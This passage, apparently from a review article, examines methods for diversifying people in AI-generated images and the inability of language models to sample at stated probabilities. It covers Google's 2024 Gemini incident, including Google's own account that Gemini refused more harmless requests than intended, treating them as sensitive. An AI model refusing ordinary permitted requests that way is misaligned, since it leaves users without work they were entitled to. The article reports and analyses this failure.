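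The reference is also a strange target, because it is a uniform mix of three gender categories. A generator that drew only men and women, in equal numbers, would score about 0.5. Park and colleagues chose the uniform mix for simplicity and acknowledge that the appropriate distribution depends on the context. FairPro's instructions call for variety without stating proportions, so they would stay the same if the target changed.

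### Rewriting the prompt or steering the embedding

A method for making the people in pictures more varied can remove a stereotype by producing a picture that doesn't match the prompt. If the prompt asks for a mover carrying boxes, for example, a picture of an empty street contains no stereotypical mover. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, therefore measured both how strongly a picture showed a stereotype and whether it still fitted the original prompt.

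The researchers took stereotypes from two collections written for testing language models and turned each into three prompts for one scene. For example, the neutral prompt "a mover helping with relocation" has one version with a man and another with a woman. They kept only the 1,831 scenes in which Qwen-Image's pictures from the neutral prompt leaned towards the stereotype. Of those pictures, 52% showed the stereotypical attribute and 5% showed its opposite. Because of this selection, the figures don't describe ordinary prompts.

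Explicit requests could also fail. In the scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the pictures that were supposed to show the opposite.

Dai and colleagues then tried two ways of changing the neutral pictures. In the first, a language model rewrote the prompt to make the picture less stereotypical. In the second, they changed the prompt's embedding directly. They encoded prompts for a woman mover and a man mover, subtracted the second embedding from the first, and added twice the difference to the neutral prompt's embedding. Unlike rewriting, this requires access to the model's internals.

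Both methods can use information about which stereotype a prompt is likely to trigger. Dai and colleagues compared supplying the correct stereotype, retrieving the closest match from their collection, and rewriting without naming a stereotype. The retrieved stereotype was correct for 40% of prompts. A vision-language model gave each picture a stereotype score $b$ from 0 to 5 and decided whether it fitted the neutral prompt ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$). The combined score is 100 times the average of $Y(1 - b/5)$, so a picture that doesn't fit the prompt scores 0 even if it is free of stereotypes.

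| Method | Stereotype score | Pictures that fit the prompt | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.39 | 87.5% | 27.4 |
| Rewriting, no stereotype named | 3.01 | 76.4% | 26.6 |
| Rewriting, closest match retrieved | 2.85 | 77.1% | 30.3 |
| Rewriting, correct stereotype supplied | 2.60 | 80.4% | 36.0 |
| Steering, closest match retrieved | 2.58 | 65.7% | 27.9 |
| Steering, correct stereotype supplied | 1.99 | 67.5% | 36.9 |

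When the language model rewrote prompts without being given the stereotype, the pictures became less stereotypical, but so many stopped fitting the prompt that there was no net gain. Its wording for the mover helps explain this. Without the stereotype, it described "a professional mover" in work attire and didn't mention gender. When given the stereotype, it added "regardless of gender", almost the same phrase that Bansal and colleagues had tested four years earlier.

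When given the correct stereotype, steering and rewriting reached similar combined scores, but steering removed more of the stereotype while rewriting kept more of the scene. Another version of steering, based on two contrasting scenes written by a language model, had the lowest stereotype score, 1.01, but only 23% of its pictures fitted the prompt.

The gains in the combined score also depend on the judge. When Dai and colleagues rescored 297 of the scenes with InternVL3, the methods still reduced the stereotype, but none significantly improved the combined score. InternVL3's scores deserve less weight because they agreed less well with human raters than the original judge's did (a correlation of 0.46 against 0.76), but an improvement that appears with only one judge is still not very secure.

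None of this measures how close the images come to a target demographic mix. A picture that contradicts the stereotype can get the best possible score, 0, so a generator that drew every mover as a woman would score better than one that drew men and women equally often. Dai and colleagues say that their labels do not define a correct mix.

### Rewriting towards a uniform target

In *KG-FairDiff*, Davoodi, Tavakoli Shiyadeh and colleagues (2026) specify that every category should have an equal share when the prompt is neutral. Their method uses a knowledge graph of about 1,200 short statements, each linking a subject to a stereotype, a counter-stereotype or a cultural practice. For each prompt, software retrieves the five closest statements, and GPT-4o uses them to rewrite the prompt. GPT-4o then scores the new prompt for bias and inclusiveness. The software accepts the new prompt if its score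 is high enough and its meaning is close enough to the original. Otherwise, it tries again, up to five times.

The test used 100 prompts covering 50 occupations, with ten pictures per prompt. FairFace, a classifier trained on photographs of faces, assigned gender, age and one of seven racial categories. Davoodi and colleagues list eight generators, but all the figures for GPT-5-image are identical to those for GPT-Image-1, leaving seven distinct sets of results. The table below shows KL divergence from equal shares for race and age. For gender, it shows total variation distance from an even split, with all occupations pooled.

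| Generator | Race, before → after | Age, before → after | Gender, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.49 → 0.90 | 0.95 → 1.17 | 0.17 → 0.06 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.15 → 0.97 | 1.72 → 1.36 | 0.04 → 0.18 |
| Zimage | 0.90 → 0.88 | 1.15 → 0.79 | 0.04 → 0.00 |
| SD Lightning | 0.72 → 0.57 | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 1.01 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.01 |
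| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 → 0.75 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 → 0.78 | 1.39 → 1.07 | 0.00 → 0.05 |

Some of the reductions in bias are substantial, but the results are not consistent. Davoodi and colleagues describe the reductions as both substantial and consistent. Qwen's race result is equivalent to going from 1.6 equally common racial groups to 2.8, out of a possible seven. An older version of Stable Diffusion, tested separately, improved even more on race, with KL divergence falling by 0.82. But racial balance got worse on all three commercial generators, whose users most need a method that works through the prompt alone. Davoodi and colleagues suggest that the generators' own diversity measures interfered, or that cultural details for different groups had conflicting effects on the pictures, but they did not test either explanation.

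The pooled gender figures also hide changes within occupations. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the average occupation's distance from an even split fell from 0.27 to 0.21, while the pooled distance rose from 0.04 to 0.18. This is probably because mostly male and mostly female occupations cancelled each other out before the rewriting, and afterwards more of them leaned the same way. On GPT-Image-1, the opposite happened. The pooled split became almost even, but the average occupation's distance rose from 0.09 to 0.13, which is a worse result for a company that wants balanced pictures of each job.

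In the test on the older Stable Diffusion, FairFace also detected 395 fewer faces after the prompts were rewritten. Davoodi and colleagues attribute this partly to FairFace's lower detection rate for some non-Western faces. If so, the figures after rewriting may understate the pictures' diversity, because the missed faces would come disproportionately from the groups the rewriting was meant to add.

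Davoodi and colleagues did not test GPT-4o's rewriting without the knowledge graph, so it is uncertain how much the graph contributed. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that stored statements can help when they name the right stereotype. But when Dai and colleagues removed each prompt's own stereotype from the collection, so that retrieval could only return another prompt's stereotype, none of their methods beat the unchanged model on the combined score.

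The method has a stated target but no way to stop when the pictures reach it. GPT-4o judges only the wording of the prompt, and the software accepts that wording before the generator makes any pictures. Nobody counts the people in the pictures until the final evaluation, and Davoodi and colleagues have not checked whether GPT-4o's scores predict those counts. In their example, the rewritten prompt adds "male" and "middle-aged" to a neutral request. If the generator followed that prompt every time, all ten pictures would show middle-aged men. A mix would require attribute-specific prompts that differ from one picture to the next.

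## Gemini's historical images and the factual cost of added diversity

A prompt can determine race and gender without mentioning them. For example, "the Founding Fathers" refers to a group of white men. In February 2024, Google's image generator varied the race and gender of people in such pictures anyway, and Google stopped it from drawing people for six months.

### What Google disclosed

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot at the start of February 2024. About three weeks later, users began posting results that they found absurd or offensive. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) mentions Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Gemini also often refused requests for pictures of white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*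 (Morris, 2024) reports that the complaints spread on 21 February and that Google paused the generation of images of people the next day.

Google's fullest explanation came on 23 February, when senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan described two faults in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The first was that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The second was that the model refused more prompts than Google intended, because it treated some harmless ones as sensitive. The first fault explains the female pope, and the second probably explains many of the refusals.

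The post does not explain what the tuning involved. It could have been further training, which changes the model's weights, or a change to the instructions Gemini followed when it passed requests to the image model, Imagen 2. Michigan Public wrote that Google had "fine-tuned" the generator, which normally means further training, but Raghavan wrote only "tuned".

Many people have assumed that Gemini added hidden words to prompts, as OpenAI had done with DALL·E 2. Raghavan doesn't mention added text or give target proportions, but the inference is reasonable. He describes the tuning as part of building the feature in the Gemini app, which he distinguishes from Google's underlying models. A chatbot that sits between the user and the image model can also easily rewrite a request.

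According to Morris, Jack Krawczyk, who led the Gemini product, wrote that Google would keep reflecting its global user base for "open-ended prompts", such as a person walking a dog, and would tune further for historical contexts. The policy therefore required a way to distinguish open-ended prompts from historical ones.

### The return of people, and what Google has published since

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, pledged to relaunch the service within weeks, but Google didn't announce its return until 28 August, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). The feature returned with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying users and in English. Google's *New in Gemini* credits technical improvements, better evaluation sets, adversarial testing and "clear product principles", but doesn't explain how the new version determines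 when to vary the demographics of the people it depicts. Google also ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals and any depiction of minors.

The later documentation is thin on this subject. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that specialist teams, separate from the developers, evaluated "representation", but gives no results and no target. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) recommends the model for "historically accurate scenes" while listing factuality and world knowledge among its limitations. Its factuality scores come from educational pictures, and it has no figures on who appears in pictures of people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) makes the same promise with the same limitations. That card does report an automated check of diversity, but of artistic style in non-natural images. (Google DeepMind has since brought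 out Nano Banana 2.1, whose card it updated in October 2026.)

Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* warns developers that the model may amplify biases and may lack the context to produce suitable pictures, and tells them to check the results themselves.

Outside tests suggest that Google's recent models more often show too little diversity than too much. In Balestri's audit, over 96% of the pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 combined were classified as "white". *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared pictures from Imagen 4 Fast with US Census figures, using prompts that gave a surname, a place or an occupation. The average total variation distance was 0.312, which means that about 31 in every 100 pictures would have to show a person of a different race to match the Census. The pictures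 underrepresented Black people whenever their Census share exceeded 5%.

Balestri tested the model through Google's API, and the Gemini app may add its own instructions, so the audit doesn't prove that Google dropped the tuning it described in 2024. But neutral prompts sent through the API produced nothing like the "range of people" that Raghavan said users would want.

### Measuring the factual cost

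*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often an instruction to diversify makes historical scenes less accurate, which a few viral pictures can't show. It tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. The researchers could not include Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people.

They first needed a record of who took part in historical events, which they built in four steps:

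1. GPT-4o listed famous events for many combinations of period, culture and majority group, along with classes of participant in each event.
2. Software searched Wikipedia for passages about the race or gender of those participants.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and recorded which group was dominant and which groups were involved at all.
4. Two people checked 130 of the entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

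The finished benchmark, DoFaiR, has 600 entries on race and 156 on gender. GPT-4o was prompted to name events in which most participants belonged to one group, so the entries are not a sample of what users ask for. Added diversity is most likely to be wrong for these events. The labels also depend on what Wikipedia's editors recorded, so a group whose participation got little notice may be counted as absent.

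For each entry, Wan and colleagues requested a picture of the faces of representative participants. They then repeated the request with one of two diversity instructions. The shorter one added "from diverse gender / racial groups". The other, taken from Bansal and colleagues, stated that all individuals can fill the role "irrespective of" gender or race. FairFace classified every face by gender and by one of seven races.

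Most of the result comes from two of the four metrics, involved accuracy and surplus diversity. Involved accuracy is the share of possible groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out, based on who took part in the event. Surplus diversity is the number of groups in the picture minus the number in the event, divided by the number of possible groups. Suppose a picture of the Founding Fathers shows white, Black and East Asian people, three of the seven possible groups. It correctly includes white people and leaves out four groups that didn't take part, so its involved accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. Its surplus diversity is (3 − 1)/7, or 29%.

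The other metrics are an F1 score, a stricter version of involved accuracy, and the accuracy of the dominant group. For race, dominant-group accuracy has a narrower range than it appears to. A picture whose most common race is wrong still scores 71%, because the remaining five races count as correctly non-dominant. DALL·E 3's fall from 77% to 72% under the diversity instructions is therefore serious.

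The results for DALL·E 3 on the two main metrics, in per cent, were:

| Words added to the request | Race: involved accuracy | Race: surplus diversity | Gender: involved accuracy | Gender: surplus diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 5.2 |
| "from diverse … groups" | 56.6 | 28.4 | 71.7 | 21.3 |
| "irrespective" sentence | 56.4 | 31.0 | 69.7 | 21.1 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 62.9 | 23.5 | 71.8 | 22.6 |
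| The same, with facts recalled by a language model | 60.9 | 26.3 | 78.1 | 10.4 |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.5 | 14.4 | 79.3 | 0.9 |

Both instructions added groups that had not been there, and accuracy fell. Wan and colleagues summarise the first effect as a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity. That figure averages relative increases of about 50% and 63% for race with increases of more than 300% for gender, where the starting value was only 5.2. (All four of DALL·E 3's gender scores for the shorter instruction are identical to Stable Diffusion's, so one set is probably a copying error.)

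Gender diversity rose with an instruction in 38.6% of cases, and accuracy fell in 68.13% of those, or 26.3% of all cases. Racial diversity rose in 54.7% of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all cases. Accuracy did not fall in roughly a third of the cases where diversity rose, which can happen when several groups really took part and the original picture had left some of them out.

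Two pictures from the same prompt also differ by chance, so some cases would have become more diverse without any instruction. Bansal and colleagues reported a control with an irrelevant sentence, but Wan and colleagues did not. Still, chance would not move the averages so far in one direction.

Errors by the annotator, FairFace, are a bigger problem for the absolute figures. In *Fact-or-Fair*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that FairFace got about 2% of gender labels and 20% of race labels wrong on generated pictures. At that rate, if race errors were independent, about two-thirds of pictures showing five people of one race would appear to include another. Some of the 19% surplus that DALL·E 3 showed with no instruction may therefore be false. The increase after the instruction is more trustworthy because FairFace labelled both sets.

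### Adding the facts to the prompt

Wan and colleagues first tried having a language model reason step by step before writing the image prompt. This recovered much of the lost accuracy on race but little on gender. Even when the model's reasoning correctly established that only men had taken part, it could still include a plan to change the gender makeup, because the diversity instruction still applied.

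Their remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, adds facts about the participants' racial or gender make-up to the prompt along with the diversity instruction. A language model either recalls these facts or extracts them from Wikipedia passages. With facts from Wikipedia, DALL·E 3 was more accurate on race than it had been with no diversity instruction, and a point more accurate on gender. When the Wikipedia facts were paired with the shorter instruction, accuracy on gender was slightly below that baseline. Stable Diffusion could not handle the longer prompts.

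The comparison favors the Wikipedia version, because Wan and colleagues retrieved its facts with the same kind of queries they had used to label the benchmark. A misleading passage could cause the same error in both the labels and the images, and the images would still score well. They also tested this version only on historical events. A system that reduced diversity in every image would do well on many of those entries, so the results don't show whether the prompt "a doctor" would still produce a demographic mix.

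### Deciding when a target applies

These results are for models from 2023 and earlier. In OpenAI's own test on prompts like "the founding fathers", GPT-4o's image generator did better than DALL·E 3, but its 3% error rate can still matter. If a service made ten million pictures a day and 1% of them showed one person from such a group, about 3,000 a day would be wrong.

In 2025, Friedrich and colleagues tested image models for both kinds of failure, using 60 short prompts and 100 pictures per prompt. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer", left race and gender open, twenty fixed the gender, and twenty fixed the race. Imagen 3, DALL·E 3 and most of the other models rarely added the wrong groups, but they showed too little variety where it was appropriate. Adobe Firefly showed the most variety on the open prompts but made more errors on the fixed ones.

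They then added diversity to Stable Diffusion 3.5 in several ways. Steering every picture towards a randomly chosen gender and race helped with pictures of a "CEO" but also changed pictures of a "pope". In the better methods, the language model Llama 3 completed a sentence several times about which genders and ancestries the subject could have. The software then varied only the attributes that the majority answer left open. Putting those attributes into the prompt worked best, ahead of using them to steer generation.

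The decision has to be made separately for each attribute. Only men can become pope, but they can come from any continent, so a target for ethnicity may make sense where a target for gender does not. Prompts that aren't about history can also limit who belongs in a picture. The Census comparison included "person with the last name Chen", which names no ethnicity but makes some far more likely than others, so an equal share for every race would be a strange target.

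For some prompts, there is no agreement on who the images should show. Friedrich and colleagues class "president of the united states" as male because every president so far has been a man. That suits a history book but not a story set in 2040. Their list of prompts with an assigned race even includes "olympic medal winner". A theatre company casting a play about the Founding Fathers may want the kind of pictures that embarrassed Google. Users can settle this by specifying the people they want, but most prompts are too short to show what the images are for.

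Image models can produce inaccurate historical pictures even without diversity instructions. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three open models to generate 30,000 pictures of everyday activities in ten periods from the seventeenth century to today, without asking for diversity. Compared with GPT-4o's estimates of who did these activities, FLUX.1 Schnell drew too many men cooking in earlier centuries and too many women in scenes of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century education. White people were generally over-represented, but scenes of religion and farming had sudden excesses of other groups.

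Those estimates are only a rough guide. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić could check them against historical statistics in just three areas (education, agriculture and work), and had to use continents in place of races. A prompt such as "a person cooking in the 17th century" also doesn't specify a country, so no single set of proportions can be accurate.

Both remedies leave the decision to a language model, which assumes that the model can tell when group differences matter. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) uses the term "contextual awareness" for the ability to differentiate between groups only when one should. As an example of a model lacking it, the paper cites Gemini recommending Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) reports that language models have consistently done badly on tasks that require treating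 groups differently. It suggests that they may have the ability but use an easier rule about fairness instead. If so, better instructions might help, but a diversity instruction in the same prompt seems likely to encourage the model to use the easier rule.

### Whether output selection would avoid the error

Output selection leaves the prompt unchanged, but it would still produce inaccurate historical images if it applied the same demographic target to the same prompts as prompt changes do. Suppose the target is an even split between women and men, the prompt is "a pope", and 3% of the generator's popes are women. To return five women and five men, the software would need to generate about 167 pictures on average. That is far more than a changed prompt would require, and the five female popes would be just as inaccurate.

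Selection can't return a group that the generator never draws. If it drew no female popes, the software would run out of attempts and the user would get ten men, which is the right result, but only by accident. Gupta and Brown found that 97% or more of the programmers drawn by Stable Diffusion looked male, so a request for an even split of programmers could also take 167 pictures. The annotator's counts would look the same in both cases, even though women are missing from the popes because of the Church's rules and from the programmers because of the model's skew.

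Huang and colleagues prove a limit that applies however the pictures come about. Take a query with $k$ possible groups, of which one is correct, and let $a$ be the share of outputs that show it. The entropy of the outputs, scaled so that an even spread scores 1, can be at most

$$-\frac{1}{\log k}\left[a\log a+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{k-1}\right]$$

The entropy reaches this maximum when the errors are spread evenly over the other groups. With two groups and 90% accuracy, it cannot exceed 0.47, and with full accuracy it is zero. The proof uses only the proportions in the final set, so it holds whether a prompt or a selection algorithm produced them.

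One possible advantage of selection is that the annotator sees the finished picture. With a target of 100% men for "a pope", the software could discard any female popes the generator had wrongly added. But someone would first have to determine that this prompt needs that target, and a prompt-writing system with the same information could have left the pope's gender alone.

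## Language models asked to pick at random

It takes many pictures to show whether a model followed a sampling instruction, such as "choose each group with equal probability". A single picture of a man is a legitimate result of a fair draw between men and women, but many pictures that all show men would indicate a failure. By contrast, one picture is enough to show whether a model followed a prompt such as "depict an older Asian woman".

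Separate calls to a language model share no memory, so each call must be a random draw with the right odds. If the odds are wrong, making more calls only repeats the error.

Most of the research on this problem uses language models that answer in text, where counting the answers needs no annotator.

### The same answer almost every time

A language model's output already involves chance. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate. Software converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A model could therefore follow an instruction to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time by giving the two answers those probabilities.

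In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether GPT-4o does this. They sent each prompt 200 times at temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

| Requested proportions | Answers |
|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B | 100% A |
| 30% A, 70% B | 100% B |
| 50%, 30% and 20% for three options | 98%, 2% and 1% (rounded) |
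| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% for five options | 100% the first option |
| Half 1 and half 5, never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% the number 1 |
| Equal shares of the numbers 1 to 5 | 94% the same number |

The instruction had an effect, since swapping the percentages switched the answer from A to B, and the model never gave the forbidden numbers 2, 3 and 4. But it gave the option with the largest share nearly every time. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports the same pattern in every model tested, even when one option was only slightly more likely than the other. With a target of 57% white people, a model that behaved this way would show white people almost every time.

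When every option should be equally likely, the model still returns some much more often than others. Asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for an integer from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. The same bias appears in names, which matters for anyone generating personas one call at a time. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a finding that one Mistral model picked "Avery" 40 times more often than expected.

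The order of the options can also affect which one is picked. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked for a random choice from left, right, up, down and fire, and "up" came out most often. When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the most common answers became "left" and "right". A user who lists demographic groups in a prompt might get a different mix by reordering them.

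### Why a higher temperature does not help

Temperature is the usual control for making a model's output more random. If option $i$ has logit $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For two options with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the odds of picking the first at temperature $T$ are $e^{(z_1-z_2)/T}$ to 1, so only the gap between the logits matters at a given temperature. At temperature 1, a 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o. That makes the odds about 2.5 million to 1, so 200 calls would almost certainly all give the same answer.

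Reducing the gap from 14.75 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's API allows at most 2. At that maximum, B would still appear only about once in 1,600 calls. The gap was 6.5 without the instruction about proportions, so stating the 70/30 target made the answers less random.

An even split is harder still, because dividing two unequal logits by the same number never makes them equal, so no temperature gives exactly 50/50. In the test with half 1s and half 5s, the logits differed by 9.21, and even a 55/45 split would need a temperature of about 46. Temperature also applies to every other token in the answer, so such a high setting would turn most text into nonsense. Gu and colleagues could set temperatures up to 10 on models they ran themselves. The results moved somewhat closer to the target but still failed statistical tests, and the models often broke the required answer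 format.

### Ten ways to word the request

Better wording might work even though changing the temperature doesn't. Jang and colleagues tried ten versions of the request on GPT-4o, with five target distributions: equal shares of five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven mixes of five options. The table shows the average total variation distance from the target.

| Version of the request | Distance |
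|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's actual past results on the task | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear earlier instructions | 0.48 |
| Past results described as those of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning about the bias | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Instructions for a sampling algorithm | 0.48 |
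| Request for a list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| Request for the probabilities, with the draw made by other software | 0.03 |

The first eight versions, which used a separate call for each answer, all failed. The last two did about as well as possible, because even a perfect random generator would show an average distance of about 0.04 from these targets in 200 draws.

The algorithm's failure is revealing. GPT-4o had to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. It applied this rule correctly in all 200 calls for the 70/30 target. But its "random" numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. (On two of the five-option targets it often ignored its own number as well.)

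Asking for probabilities is an easy test when the prompt already contains them, since the model only has to copy them. Writing a list of 20 is harder, but the model still doesn't pick the entries at random. Jang and colleagues found that the lists came out in nearly the same order every time, with heads and tails alternating in the coin-flip lists. A user who kept only the first entry of each list would therefore keep getting the same answer, and in a separate test, one-item lists did as badly as single requests. A list can supply the right proportions, but the user should shuffle it. Otherwise, if the list always starts with a woman and the first prompt is always for a nurse, every nurse will be a woman.

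### What instruction tuning changes

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Jang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, and the tuned version was further from the target each time. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The base models were also unreliable, and all three failed on both uneven five-option targets.

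The developers of OLMo-2 have released a copy of the model from each stage of training, which shows where the error builds up:

| OLMo-2 after | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base training | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, on example answers | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimisation, on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning, with automatically checked answers | 0.442 |

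Extra training alone doesn't explain the rise. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code, but not on instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model. The base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned models did not, which may have affected the comparison. To address this, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and found that the distance rose as they added more of the weight changes from instruction tuning. These experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the effect is in the biggest models.

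Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a partial explanation. They argue that people who rate answers prefer familiar text, even when two answers are equally correct. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating, raters did tend to find the more typical answer more helpful. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the base model's probabilities, $\alpha$ the strength of this preference, and $\beta$ the penalty for moving away from the base model during training. Among equally good answers, training then leads to

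$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any $\gamma$ above 1 exaggerates existing preferences. With $\gamma = 5$, for example, a 60/40 split becomes 88/12.

Preference training can't be the whole cause, because OLMo-2's distance had already risen from 0.236 to 0.321 before that training began. The formula also describes a model moving towards the answer its base model was most likely to give, whereas GPT-4o switched from A to B when the stated percentages were swapped. Training that rewards one correct answer per question may have taught models to treat "70%" as a clue to the correct answer, though no experiment has isolated this effect.

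### Describing a population

A test of how well a model describes a distribution is fairer when the prompt does not supply the proportions. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. In one method, GPT-4o answered each question once for each of 100 personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated the distribution of the population's answers in a single call.

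The pooled persona answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 for the direct descriptions. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question did not help (0.48). When the researchers repeated the same question to the same persona 50 times, 57% of the persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Varying the order of the options and the phrasing between calls reduced the distance to 0.36, which partly helps users who need a separate answer from each persona.

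A distance of 0.22 is still a large error, so the model's description is a substitute for survey data only where nobody has any.

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, a method that asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. For example, the prompt requests five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. According to the researchers, a request for one answer tends to produce the most typical answer, a request for a list tends to produce an even spread, and a request for probabilities tends to produce the proportions the model learned from its training text. In creative writing, outputs from Verbalized Sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests.

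Whether asking a model for answers with probabilities helps with demographics depends on where the target comes from. Users who already have a target don't need the model to estimate one, and the model's estimate can reflect the skew of web text. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet assigned to US states closely matched how often each state's name occurs in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12). They would not match a target of equal shares, because the web mentions California more often than Wyoming. Similarly, if a user asked for likely doctors with probabilities, the answer might reproduce the skew that the user wanted to remove.

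Asking the model to add probabilities may not increase variety much, either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with Verbalized Sampling. Llama 8B did slightly better with Verbalized Sampling.

Verbalized Sampling can also produce too much variety. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared three models' answers with survey responses from Turkey. The method brought all three models closer to the real proportions, but the standard deviation of their answers rose from about half that of the human answers to between 1.26 and 1.37 times that of the human answers.

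The proportions for each attribute can be correct while the combinations of attributes are wrong. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) found that a model fine-tuned on text by different demographic groups matched human answers to single survey questions better than persona prompts did, but neither method reproduced the correlations between answers to different questions. A demographic target has the same weakness if it lists ages and ethnicities separately, since a population's older members may have a different ethnic mix from its younger ones.

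### Newer models, reasoning and code

Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five other models. The table shows each model's most common "random" number from 1 to 100 and its average distance over the same five targets when the model was asked for one answer per call.

| Model | Most common number (share of calls) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 (78%) | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 (11%) | 0.29 |
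| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 (91%) | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 (33%) | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (89%) | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 (100%) | 0.47 |

GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o, but its flips of a fair coin still split about 70/30. When asked for lists of 20, all five newer models came within 0.05 of every target.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to sample from 15 distributions. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten models failed on all 15. The test is strict enough that a model returning 74/26 for a 70/30 target would fail, but larger errors are common. When Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.5 Flash to inspect each of four servers with equal probability, it chose one server in only about 0.1% of 1,024 calls.

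Reasoning before answering usually isn't enough to make a model's choices match the target. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, the models' written reasoning showed that they understood the target, but their choices still missed it. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, made reasoning more useful with a prompt that tells the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from the string, for instance by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after dividing by the number of options.

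A string can work where a single "random" number fails because the biases in its characters largely cancel out when their codes are added. Suppose the model picks between two options by whether the sum is even or odd, and each character has an even code 80% of the time. If the characters are independent, the sum of ten codes will be even 50.3% of the time.

With a target of 30% heads and 70% tails, this method cut DeepSeek-R1's error, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, from 0.070 to 0.0015. A random number generator scored 0.0019 with the same number of draws. GPT-4o's error fell from 0.117, the value for a model that always answers tails, to 0.010, about five times the generator's error. So prompts alone can make some text models choose at random with nearly the right frequencies. The model must be able to do the arithmetic, and the method often fails on models with fewer than about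 8 billion parameters. The bias can also return if a model uses only the first character of its string.

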